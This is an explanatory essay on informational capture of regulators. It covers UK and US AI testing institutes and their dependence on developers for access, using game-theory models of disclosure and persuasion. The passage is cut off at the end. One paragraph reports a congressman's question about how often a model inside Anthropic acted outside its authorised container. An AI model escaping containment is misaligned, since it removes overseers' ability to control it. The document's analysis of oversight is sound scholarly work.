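# Informational Capture: When Regulators Depend on Industry for Expertise and Access

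## How a regulator comes to depend on the firms it oversees

Informational capture is the influence a regulated firm gains over its regulator by controlling information, expertise or access the regulator needs. It does not require money or job offers. Because the regulator must learn from the firm to do its work, the firm can influence what it learns. Scholars have mostly studied the problem in older, technically complex industries such as finance. Since 2023 it has also arisen in artificial intelligence testing, where governments examine new models that only their makers possess.

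A refusal in September 2026 illustrates this dependence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests the most capable AI models, before release where it can. It had examined earlier models from the American developer Anthropic before they were released. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners only. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relayed Financial Times reporting, Anthropic declined to submit the model to AISI but gave access to similar American organisations. At about the same time, its rival OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before the public release.

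Anthropic gave the institute no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. By 25 September, Kelly (2026) had reported Anthropic's second refusal within a month in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, and other outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. On 12 October, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models again. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes the agreements behind this testing as voluntary. Narayan conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about how long any such outcome would last.

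Nobody has shown that Anthropic refused in order to influence AISI's findings, and the US government may have had more to do with the later refusals than either company did. But the episode leaves little doubt that AISI could only ask, and that the developer or its own government could refuse.

### The three parties and what each of them knows

The firm knows the most about its product because it built it, has seen it fail, and knows which tests it never ran. It wants to sell the product, spend little on compliance, and keep its secrets from rivals. It usually also wants to avoid a disaster, so its interests partly overlap with the public's, and much of the theory depends on how large that overlap is.

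A regulator knows only what it can find out for itself and what the firm shows it. It wants to do its job well, but its budget is limited and it will need the same firm's help again next year. Budgets can be very small. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of AISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what AISI gets, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

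The regulator reports to a political principal, the legislature or government that appoints it and acts on its findings. The principal knows less than either the regulator or the firm. When Anthropic announced the first Mythos model earlier in 2026, AISI tested it and found it substantially better at cyberattack than any model the institute had assessed before. The UK government then included this finding in an open letter warning business leaders, along with AISI's estimate that the cyber capabilities of leading models were doubling every four months, rather than every eight as it had previously estimated. Ministers could not have established any of this themselves, and AISI could not have assessed Mythos without being able to run it. The principal therefore relies on the regulator, which relies on the firm, so a weakness in the relationship between firm and regulator also affects the principal,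 who is in no position to notice it.

Legislators also depend on others for information. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne chairs a House of Commons committee that was then finishing an inquiry into AI and the workforce, and he called the meeting central to gathering its evidence.

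Governments want sound advice from the bodies they fund, but they also want achievements they can point to. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords exchange in June 2026 in which the government's spokesman cited AISI's early access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, as evidence that the country was not a bystander. Once ministers count access as an achievement, a tester that loses it disappoints its own government as well as losing the chance to examine the model.

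### Data, knowledge and cooperation

Some facts exist only in a firm's files. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models, and a US congressman, Greg Casar, asked the company for the logs. Representative Casar's office (2026) told Anthropic in September that its reply had left out the logs and had not addressed how many times in the past year a model running inside the company had acted outside its authorised container, the closed computing environment meant to hold it. Casar is a legislator, not a regulator, but an agency with no power to demand the logs would be in the same position. Outsiders have also had to rely on firms for the results of safety tests. According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and neither governments nor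 other outsiders could verify the results.

A regulator that has a firm's data may still need help interpreting it, and the people best able to help often work for the firm. In an account of its work with AISI and CAISI, Anthropic describes giving government testers the scores from its classifiers, the filters that judge whether an exchange with the model is dangerous. Its staff also held frequent technical "deep-dives" with the testers and were in daily contact with them during critical phases. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but it also means that the testers' understanding of the system came partly from the people who built it. An explanation can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true.

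A regulator may also need the firm to lend a product, open a system or make its engineers available. The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its work on safeguards benefited from in-depth access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, including tools and safeguard details that the companies do not publish. Mythos 5.1 is a clear example of a firm withholding such help. By contrast, the US road-safety agency crash-tests cars with dummies inside and shares the data with the public, as the Associated Press notes. It does not need the manufacturer to supply the car, because anyone can buy one once it is on sale. An unreleased AI model sits on its developer's computers, so a tester can reach it only if the developer agrees (voluntary access) or a law requires the developer to open it and penalizes refusal (compelled access).

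A public body can suffer from one of these shortages without the others. According to NDTV Profit, AISI is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful AI models, but its funding did not get it access to Mythos 5.1. An agency with a legal right to all of a firm's documents may be no better off if nobody on its staff can tell which ones matter.

### When influence amounts to capture

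*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines regulatory capture as the result or process by which an industry consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". People often use "capture" more loosely, for any regulation that an industry likes. The stricter definition covers both the law as legislators write it and the way officials apply it.

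To show capture on these terms, a critic must first give an account of the public interest that others could in principle show to be wrong. The critic must then show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry acted on purpose and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A motive is not enough, and neither is a benefit to firms, since they can also profit from mistakes or from rules that serve everyone. Carpenter and Moss accept that such a high standard may lead scholars to miss real cases, but they think false diagnoses are far more common.

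Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Suppose a safety rule would bring the public a net benefit of 100 if officials wrote and enforced it faithfully. If industry influence cuts the benefit to 60, the capture is weak, because the public is still better off with the rule than without it. If the benefit falls below zero, the capture is strong, and the public would do better to abolish the rule or to replace both the rule and the agency. The test concerns results rather than motives, so an agency that sought only to please its industry could still count as weakly captured if the public gained on balance. Critics of regulation have often moved straight from evidence of industry influence to a call for deregulation, which follows only if the capture is strong. Deregulation can also be a symptom of capture. Carpenter and Moss call it corrosive capture when firms get rules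 weakened or left unenforced, and they believe that most of the recent complaints about capture concern such cases.

Informational capture fits the definition of regulatory capture a little awkwardly, because the influence need not be planned. *Reforming Regulation*, a report by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, defines informational capture without mentioning intent: it exists when most of the people who inform a regulator share one perspective. The report cites a study of the Volcker Rule, an American restriction on banks' trading for their own profit. Of the 450 meetings that regulators held on the rule, 419, or 93.1%, were with financial institutions, their trade associations or their law firms. This imbalance does not yet prove capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard, because the count of meetings doesn't show whether the final rule moved away from the public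 interest or whether the meetings caused any such shift. Informational capture is therefore best understood as a kind of influence that may or may not amount to full regulatory capture.

Informational capture shapes what officials know, whereas a bribe pays them to decide against what they know. The promise of a later job in industry can also sway officials, but a regulator whose staff never leave for industry can still depend on its data. Through shared identity, which Carpenter and Moss discuss as cultural capture, officials in long contact with an industry come to think as it does. But even an official who distrusts a firm may have no other source to consult.

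A current British dispute illustrates the jobs route. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee chair Chi Onwurah objected that the chair of ARIA, a public funder of research, meant to keep that post while taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. She called this a clear conflict of interest. Her objection would apply even if Anthropic told the government everything it knew. In practice the routes can overlap, since daily calls with a firm's engineers give regulators knowledge and also make them familiar with the firm's staff.

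### Testers that advise and do not license

Theories of capture mostly concern agencies that can grant licences, set prices or impose fines. AISI and CAISI do none of these things. The UK government wrote at the outset that AISI "is not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe and would not be responsible for release decisions. In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers. Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and did not commit to any such powers. CAISI, which is part of the standards institute NIST, does similar work. NIST (2025) describes this work as measurement, developing standards and searching for security flaws with developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and according to Insurance Journal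 (2026) it calls itself the "industry's primary point of contact within the US government".

The American government has power over AI models, but a tester such as CAISI can only supply evidence for an order, not issue one. On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, of which CAISI is a division, directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models. According to Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time and had to disable both models worldwide within hours. The Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

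For such bodies, capture must mean influence over what they examine, conclude and publish. A developer might give testers an older version of a model or too little time with the new one, or persuade them that an alarming result has an innocent explanation. The testers might also withhold a finding. Each of these matters because it can affect what the principal does next. The UK government's warning to businesses, for example, had no legal force and rested only on AISI's word.

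When a tester stops publishing, it may have yielded to the firms it tests or to its own government, or it may be short of staff, and it is hard to tell which from the silence alone. By November 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The Associated Press reported that some critics feared the centre might alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Yet the pressure in that account comes from the executive branch, and OpenAI, one of the companies the centre tests, had been asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

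### What people disagree about

Few people deny that regulators depend on firms in these ways, but they disagree about what follows. Part of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether the dependence changes decisions. A regulator that knows its informant has a stake in the outcome can discount what it hears, check a sample, or assume the worst about anything the firm leaves out. A firm's control over information may give it very little influence over regulators who do this well, but a great deal over those who are too busy or cannot tell a slanted account from a fair one.

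A regulator swayed by a firm might still make better decisions than it would have without the firm's information. Whether relying on the firm does more good than harm depends heavily on the alternative. AISI's position looks weak compared with that of an ideal tester who has full access and needs no one's goodwill, but valuable compared with that of ministers who have no test results at all. Critics of industry information tend to make the first comparison and defenders the second, so they can agree on all the facts of a case and still reach opposite conclusions.

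The remaining disagreement is about remedies. Legislators could compel access, agencies could hire their own experts, and either could seek out informants whose interests differ from the firm's. Those who regard the dependence as a form of capture tend to expect such measures to help a good deal, while those who trace it to the complexity of modern industries expect less, because a new legal power does not make a difficult system easier to understand. In September 2026 Onwurah asked the UK government whether voluntary commitments from AI companies remained sufficient or whether ministers were considering statutory requirements.

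## What an interested informant can get a regulator to believe

A firm that wants lighter rules will describe its product flatteringly, and a competent regulator expects this. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied how much information can still pass between two such parties, and both sides of the dispute about capture accept their results. Kamenica (2019), reviewing one branch of this work, lists three ways to change what people do: alter their incentives, for example with payments or threats; make something easier for them to achieve; or give them information. The models below cover only the third. They also assume that the regulator knows what the firm wants, knows that the firm chose its words or evidence accordingly, and draws the correct inference.

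How much such a regulator learns depends on what it can check. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, treat regulators' fact-finding as a strategic game and point out that an agency needs to know what causes a harm, which remedies would work and what each would cost. When Firestone tyres began to blow out, the American road-safety agency had to work out how much of the trouble came from heat or underinflation, how much from the tyres' design and manufacture, and how much from the vehicles. A manufacturer's estimate of what a redesign would cost is much harder to test than a claim about a failed tyre, which an engineer can cut open.

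### Claims that nobody can check

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can check it. The standard model comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

Suppose a product's danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the firm knows this number. The regulator chooses how strict to be, on the same scale, and wants strictness to equal danger. The firm wants strictness to be 0.1 lower than the danger. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss.

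The two sides barely disagree, but the firm still can't credibly report an exact figure. If the regulator believed its reports, a firm with a danger of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get exactly what it wanted. If the regulator anticipated this and added 0.1 to every report, the firm would report 0.4 instead, and so on.

A vaguer message can. Let the firm say only whether danger is below or above some cutoff, *c*. A regulator who hears "below" knows that danger lies between 0 and *c*, and its best choice is the midpoint, *c*/2. If it hears "above", its best choice is (1 + *c*)/2. For the firm to have no reason to lie, a firm whose danger is exactly *c* must be indifferent between the two messages. (If it preferred one of them, firms just across the line would prefer it too, and would send it falsely.) That firm wants strictness of *c* − 0.1, which must therefore lie halfway between the regulator's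 two choices:

*c* − 0.1 = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2] = *c*/2 + ¼

This gives *c* = 0.7. The firm says "below 0.7" or "above 0.7", and the regulator sets strictness at 0.35 or 0.85. A firm at the cutoff would like 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both. Firms with safer products prefer 0.35 and firms with more dangerous ones prefer 0.85, so every firm truthfully reports which side of the cutoff its product is on.

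With no information, the regulator would choose 0.5 every time, for an expected squared error of 1/12, or 0.083. Knowing that danger lies within a range of width *w* cuts the error to *w*²/12. The message leaves a range of 0.7 in seven cases out of ten and a range of 0.3 in the other three, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.49/12 + 0.3 × 0.09/12, or 0.031. The message therefore reduces the regulator's expected error by more than 60%, even though nobody can check it.

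The firm can't do better by adding a third message. The same indifference condition, applied at each boundary, requires every range to be 0.4 wider than the one above it, so three ranges would need a total width of more than 1.2, and only 1 is available. The condition also makes the ranges unequal, so a true admission is worth more to the regulator than a true reassurance. "Above 0.7", the message the firm would rather not send, narrows the danger to a range 0.3 wide, while the reassuring message leaves a range 0.7 wide.

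If the firm wants strictness lower by some other amount, *b*, the cutoff becomes 0.5 + 2*b*. At *b* = 0.25 the cutoff reaches 1, so "below" covers every product. When the disagreement is 0.25 or more, the regulator learns nothing from the firm, even though both still want stricter rules for more dangerous products.

Sobel and Crawford proved that, under standard assumptions, the informed party always divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range holds the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a sound one, so the theorem stands. The theorem sets an upper limit on what talk can achieve, but there is always another equilibrium in which the firm says nothing useful and the regulator ignores it.

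The firm's lack of credibility also hurts the firm. In the example, its expected loss is 0.041, compared with 0.01 if the regulator knew the truth. Before learning how dangerous its product is, the firm would commit to full honesty if it could, and it has some reason to welcome an inspector who makes its claims believable.

### Evidence that a firm can withhold but not fake

A firm can withhold verifiable evidence, such as a signed laboratory report, but can't fake it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to two 1981 articles, one by Grossman and one by Milgrom. Their result is much more encouraging for regulators.

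Suppose that danger is measured on the same scale and every firm holds a report showing its product's danger exactly. Each firm wants the least strictness possible, whatever the danger, so cheap talk would be worthless. If the regulator treated a silent firm as average, with a danger of 0.5, every firm whose report showed a lower danger would disclose it. The silent firms would then be those between 0.5 and 1, whose average is 0.75, so the regulator should treat silence as 0.75. The firms between 0.5 and 0.75 would then gain by disclosing. Once they did, the average among the silent firms would rise to 0.875, and more firms would disclose. The process ends only when the regulator treats silence as a danger of 1 and every firm, except perhaps the very worst, has disclosed.

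So a regulator with no power to demand a report can in principle obtain it by assuming the worst about any firm that withholds it, which would make voluntary disclosure nearly as good as compulsory disclosure. But this works only if the regulator knows that the report exists and is willing to act on its absence. Disclosure must also not harm the firm. If a report would help rivals as well as the regulator, a firm with moderately good news may withhold it, and withholding no longer identifies the worst products. Firms may also have other reasons to withhold a report. AISI could hardly conclude from Anthropic's refusal that Mythos 5.1 was unusually dangerous, because American developers might have been responding to wishes in Washington.

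Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examines why company managers often hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. Protecting trade secrets can't be the reason. Dye argues that outsiders don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one who has no news.

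To see how much this matters, suppose that only half of all firms have a report and that a firm without one can't prove it. There will be some level of danger, *T*, at which a firm with a report is indifferent between disclosing it and staying silent. That level must equal the average danger among silent firms, because this is how strictly the regulator will treat them. The silent group consists of all the firms with no report, whose average danger is 0.5, and the firms whose reports show a danger above *T*:

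*T* = [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *T*) × (1 + *T*)/2] ÷ [0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − *T*)]

The solution is about 0.586. Firms whose products have a danger below this disclose their reports and the rest hide them, so 41% of all firms with evidence say nothing. The regulator treats a product with a danger of 0.95 the same as one with a danger of 0.6, or a perfectly safe product that nobody has tested. About three in ten of the silent firms are hiding a report, and the regulator can't tell which.

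Being more confident that the evidence exists helps a regulator less than one might expect. If nine firms in ten have a report, the cutoff rises only to 0.76, and nearly a quarter of the firms with a report still hide it. A firm therefore benefits from being vague about which tests it has run and which records it keeps. Representative Casar could treat Anthropic's silence about models acting outside their containers as bad news only if he knew that the company had counted such incidents.

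A whole industry can also stay quiet. Coglianese and colleagues compare this to a collective action problem, in which each firm does best if they all withhold information but may be tempted to disclose it. They think regulators can sometimes exploit that temptation.

### Choosing what to test

The cases so far assume that the firm knows the truth and chooses what to reveal. A firm can also influence a decision by choosing what anyone, itself included, will find out. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a pharmaceutical company that decides which animal tests to run first. Similarly, a developer that gives a government tester only a few days with its model decides part of the test's design, whatever questions the testers write.

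Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed how much such choices can influence a decision even if the firm reports every result truthfully. Their example of a prosecutor and a judge applies directly to product approval. A product is safe with probability 0.3, and neither the firm nor the regulator knows whether it is. The regulator approves the product if it judges it at least 50% likely to be safe, while the firm wants approval whether or not it is safe. The firm picks the test and must report the outcome, and the regulator knows exactly how the test works.

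With no test, the regulator rejects everything. With a perfect test, it approves the 30% of products that are safe. The firm's best test passes every safe product and three-sevenths of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 products, all 30 safe ones pass, along with 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A product that passes is therefore exactly 50% likely to be safe, and the regulator approves it. The regulator ends up approving 60% of products, although it knows that 70% are unsafe and that the firm designed the test to maximize approvals.

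The regulator gains nothing from this test. If it had rejected all 100 products without testing, it would have decided 70 cases correctly and wrongly turned away 30 safe products. With the test, it still decides 70 correctly, but its 30 mistakes are now approvals of unsafe products. A threshold of 50% means that the regulator considers the two kinds of mistake equally bad, so it has no reason to ignore the result, and the firm gets all the benefit of the testing.

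In a test of this kind, a failure proves that the product is unsafe, because safe products always pass. A pass is only just convincing enough for the regulator to approve the product. If it were any more convincing, the firm could let more unsafe products pass and still win approval.

A more demanding regulator forces the firm to be more informative. The highest approval rate the firm can achieve is the prior probability of safety divided by the threshold, which here is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If the regulator insisted on 75% confidence, the firm could obtain only 40%, with a test that let through 10 unsafe products instead of 30. At 90%, it could obtain about 33%, barely more than the 30% of products that are safe.

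The firm gains from designing the test here because approval is all or nothing. Evidence that makes the regulator more pessimistic does not hurt the firm, since the regulator would have rejected the product anyway, while evidence that makes the regulator just optimistic enough wins approval. Suppose the regulator instead adjusted strictness smoothly to its estimate of danger. A firm that wanted as little strictness as possible would then gain nothing on average from designing the test, provided that each extra unit of strictness hurt it equally. The firm in the cheap-talk example would choose the most revealing test, because it is also hurt when strictness is poorly matched to the danger. Agencies that can only license or refuse are therefore more vulnerable to test design than agencies that can adjust how strict they are.

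Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the firm can't suppress or distort a test result. A firm that can run ten tests in private and show the regulator two has a further advantage, because it can both choose which tests to run and hide some of the results.

### Lost precision and bias

The regulator's beliefs are right on average in all of these cases. In the cheap-talk example, it sets strictness at 0.35 seven times in ten and at 0.85 three times in ten, which averages 0.5, the same as the average danger. It treats silent firms as being as dangerous as silent firms are on average. After the slanted test, it thinks a product is 50% likely to be safe in 60 of 100 cases and certainly unsafe in the other 40, so the average probability it gives to a product being safe is 30%, the same as before the test.

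A firm can make a rational regulator's beliefs less precise, but it can't make the whole industry look safer than it is. This follows from Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Someone who applies it correctly can't expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a particular direction, because if they could, they would have moved them already. The resulting errors go both ways. In the cheap-talk example, a product with a danger of 0.69 and a harmless one are both treated as 0.35, which is too lenient for the first and too strict for the second, so safe firms have good reason to resent the industry's lack of credibility.

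The slanted test doubles approvals, compared with a perfect one, without misleading the regulator about the average product. So a pattern of decisions that favours industry doesn't prove that anybody was fooled. Depending on firms for information won't by itself make regulators systematically underestimate danger, so a critic who blames that dependence needs to name some further cause.

One candidate is credulity. *Non-Fully Strategic Information Transmission* adds to Sobel and Crawford's model the possibility that some receivers follow whatever advice they get and some senders are honest. Messages then become inflated but detailed, and the outcome is biased on average. In the running example, a regulator who believed every report would set strictness about 0.1 too low each time. Its expected squared error would still be just under 0.01, the same as if it had let the firm set its own rules,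 and well below the sceptic's 0.031. The gain in precision can outweigh the bias when interests are close, but not when they are far apart. If the firm wanted strictness lower by 0.4, believing it would produce an error of about 0.12, compared with 0.083 from ignoring it.

A regulator may also reason correctly from a wrong estimate of what firms know. Suppose it thinks half of all firms have a safety report when nine in ten do. It will assign silent firms a danger of 0.586, and firms whose reports show more danger than that will hide them. The true average danger among silent firms is then about 0.73, so the regulator will be too lenient towards them until it revises its estimate of how many firms have reports. The soft-capture view concerns another possibility, that a regulator might have its own reasons to pass on a flattering account it could have checked.

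### Do people discount enough?

Experiments can test whether real people are as sceptical as these models require. Cai and Wang (2003) tested cheap talk on students at the University of California, Los Angeles, in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, a working paper later published in a journal as Cai and Wang (2006). A computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 at random and showed the number to a sender, who sent a message about it to a receiver. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9 and earned more the closer it was to the true number. The sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded the true number by a fixed amount, which both players knew. Cai and Wang varied this amount and never paired the same two people twice, so nobody could build a reputation.

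The results below are correlations, where 1 means that two things move together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

| Amount by which the sender wants the choice to exceed the truth | Truth and message: predicted | Truth and message: actual | Message and choice: predicted | Message and choice: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.924 |
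| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.542 |

As interests moved apart, senders revealed less and receivers relied on them less, as Sobel and Crawford's model predicts. But except in the first row, where the model predicts complete honesty, senders revealed more and receivers relied on them more than predicted. With a gap of 4, the model predicts that messages carry no information and receivers always choose 5. Senders were more truthful than that, so receivers had some reason to rely on the messages, but they relied on them too much. The message "9" made up 332 of the 580 messages in that condition. The true number behind it averaged 5.96, and receivers chose 6.61 on average.

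Receivers' choices were biased as well as less precise. By Cai and Wang's figures, the choices averaged 5.59 across all 580 rounds while the true values averaged 4.95, so the error went in the direction senders wanted. Receivers earned 65.84 points a round, but would have earned about 71.59 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. Senders earned 36.89 points, more than the predicted 29.46.

Practice didn't help receivers. Cai and Wang had 32 students play 31 rounds with the gap fixed at 4 and showed them the true number after each round, and receivers earned less in the last six rounds (61.60 points) than in the first five (67.76). Deference to expertise did not seem to explain their trust, because receivers were about as trusting when they knew that the sender's information was sometimes wrong. Many players followed simple rules, such as always telling the truth as a sender or always believing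 the sender as a receiver.

Other studies have found much the same. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, report that 25 years of such experiments support the prediction that people reveal less as interests diverge, but give little or no support to the predicted division into ranges. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, again found overcommunication among Taiwanese students, though behaviour came closer to the prediction when they cut the game from five possible numbers to three. If people discount biased claims better in simpler settings, regulators of complicated products may have more trouble than these students did. On the other hand, agencies have trained staff and years of experience with the same firms, which the students lacked.

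Frechette (2017) tested all three kinds of communication in an experiment. Senders were more informative, and receivers more receptive, when the information was verifiable. Senders who could commit in advance to a way of reporting learned to exploit that power, and they gave more information to receivers who demanded more, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory implies. However, senders conveyed more than the theory predicts when the information was verifiable and less when it wasn't.

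People also seem to misread silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, gave senders private information that they could disclose or withhold, and asked both senders and receivers what they expected the other to do. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders had left out, and their stated beliefs show that this was a mistake in their reasoning, not just carelessness in their choices. This mistake prevents unravelling, in which receivers' suspicion of silence leads senders to disclose everything. Receivers made it when they lacked repeated feedback, which regulators often lack too. If a firm withholds a bad report and no accident follows, the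 agency may never learn that the report existed.

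## The soft-capture view: passing on the firm's information because it is cheaper

In the models above, regulators want only to make the right decision and can check the firm's account without effort. In practice, an independent estimate takes staff and time. In *A theory of soft capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2010) model a regulator who saves that effort by giving the government the firm's own, less accurate information, which also benefits the firm. They call this soft capture.

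Agrell and Gautier give the example of Sweden's national energy regulator, which oversaw 180 electricity distributors serving five million households. The government asked it to regulate the quality of their service. In 2001 it endorsed a voluntary scheme of repayments for power cuts that the distributors' trade association had developed. When Parliament again pressed for independent rules, the regulator's proposal drew on the structure and the amounts in the industry's scheme. Another example is the technical code for connecting Europe's electricity grids. The grid operators' own organisation started work in July 2009, but the European agency responsible for the code was not due to start until March 2011. Agrell and Gautier also cite the American workplace-safety agency's use of inflated industry estimates of what its rules would cost. These cases motivate the model but don't test it. In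 the two European cases, there is no evidence that the regulator would have produced something more accurate by itself.

### Who knows what, and who pays whom

The model has three parties: a government, a regulator and a firm that sells its output to the government under contract. The firm's cost per unit is either low or high, and only the firm knows which. The government decides how much to buy and what to pay, so it wants to know the firm's cost.

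The regulator can, with some effort, produce a signal, which is a piece of evidence that points to "low cost" or "high cost". The signal is right with a known probability, called its accuracy. The firm can produce its own signal without effort, but it is less accurate. The government can see that a report has arrived, but not who produced it or how good it is, so its simplest option is to pay the regulator a fee for each report, just large enough to cover the effort of producing one. Nobody can punish the regulator or the firm if the signal is wrong.

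The government sets the fee first. The regulator then either does the work or takes the firm's signal, and reports to the government. After reading the report, the government offers the firm a choice of contracts.

### A worked example

Suppose the firm's cost per unit is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and *q* units are worth 20*q* − *q*²/2 to the government. The regulator's signal costs 0.2 to produce and is right nine times in ten, while the firm's is right eight times in ten.

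The government offers two contracts, one for high-cost firms and one for low-cost firms. The high-cost contract pays 2 per unit, which just covers a high-cost firm's expenses. A low-cost firm could take that contract and make a profit of 1 per unit, so the government must make the low-cost contract equally profitable for it. This profit is the firm's information rent, the extra it keeps because the government does not know its costs. At 1 per unit, the rent equals the number of units in the high-cost contract, so the government can reduce it only by buying less from a high-cost firm than it would otherwise want.

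If rent were no concern, the government would buy 18 units from a high-cost firm, because beyond that point another unit is worth less than 2. Let *p* be the probability that the firm is low-cost. Buying slightly less than *q* saves 1 per unit in rent with probability *p*, and loses 18 − *q* per unit in forgone value with probability 1 − *p*. The two balance at

*q* = 18 − *p*/(1 − *p*)

With no signal, *p* is 0.5, the government puts 17 units in the high-cost contract, and a low-cost firm's rent is 17. If the regulator does the work and reports "low cost", *p* rises to 0.9 and the quantity drops to 9. If it reports "high cost", *p* falls to 0.1 and the quantity rises to 17.89. A low-cost firm gets a "low cost" report nine times in ten, so its expected rent is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 17.89, or 9.89.

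If the regulator passes on the firm's signal and the government knows this, the government trusts the report less and cuts the quantity less, to 14 or 17.75. The low-cost firm's expected rent rises to 14.75. A high-cost firm breaks even in every case, so it loses nothing. The regulator still collects its fee of 0.2 without doing any work.

The government gains less when the regulator passes on the firm's signal. An honest regulator's signal is worth 1.78 more to the government than no signal, or 1.58 after the fee. The firm's signal is worth only 0.56 more, or 0.36 after the fee. By Carpenter and Moss's test, this is weak capture, because the government still does better with the regulator than without one.

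A government that mistook the firm's signal for the regulator's own would fare much worse. It would cut the high-cost quantity to 9 on evidence that is wrong twice as often as it thought. It would end up 0.89 worse off than with no regulator, which makes the capture strong. The low-cost firm's rent would be only 10.78, so the firm prefers a government that knows where its reports come from.

Agrell and Gautier describe the firm's information as biased, but in their equations it is only noisier. It makes a low-cost firm look like a high-cost one as often as the reverse. The government loses precision, as in the cheap-talk model, but is not misled on average if it knows how accurate the information is.

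In the example, soft capture costs the government 1.22, while the firm gains 2.43, averaged over both kinds of firm. The firm gains more than the government loses because the government buys more from high-cost firms when it has less reason to reduce the rent of low-cost ones. Agrell and Gautier count only the effect on the government and give the firm's profit no weight. Pflüger (2020), in *Soft regulatory capture*, a master's thesis that Agrell supervised, lets the government give that profit some weight. Such a government employs regulators less readily and is less willing to pay to prevent capture, because lowering the firm's rent matters less to it.

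### Collusion without a deal

In earlier economic models of capture, the firm had to pay the regulator. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, argued that coalitions within an organisation can greatly reduce both supervision and the information that reaches the top. Laffont and Tirole later applied this approach to regulated industries. In these models, the regulator sometimes finds evidence that would reduce the firm's rent, and the firm is willing to pay the regulator to bury it rather than report it. The payment may be cash, a later job or some other favour. The government must design the regulator's pay so that reporting is worth more than the bribe.

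Such a bargain is hard to keep. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that the law forbids formal exchanges of favours between officials and firms, so a firm can offer only an informal promise. The official may refuse because the firm might not honour it. Soft capture avoids this problem because neither side owes the other anything. The firm hands over its report, and the regulator can use it or throw it away, but using it takes less work than gathering its own information.

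Soft capture also differs from bribery in that the regulator never looks for damaging evidence, whereas in the bribery models it usually has the evidence and hides it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) comes closer to soft capture by letting the supervisor stop monitoring, but the firm still pays the supervisor to do so. An investigator would find no payments at a softly captured agency, and a ban on gifts or on later jobs in the industry would not change its behaviour.

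The theory appealed to its inventors largely because it could explain capture without bribes. In *Rethinking Regulatory Capture*, Agrell and Gautier (2012) describe it as a paradox that economists explain capture by bribes and promised jobs, and recommend remedies to match, when neither those forms of capture nor the remedies are common in practice. Industry-funded studies, consultants and lobbyists, by contrast, are widespread. They quote a lobbyist from an earlier study who was surprised by how often ministry officials phoned to ask for data that the lobbyist assumed they already had. But a scarcity of proven bribes is weak evidence for soft capture in particular, because regulators might favour firms for other reasons, or might favour them less than critics suppose.

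### Why a government might put up with it

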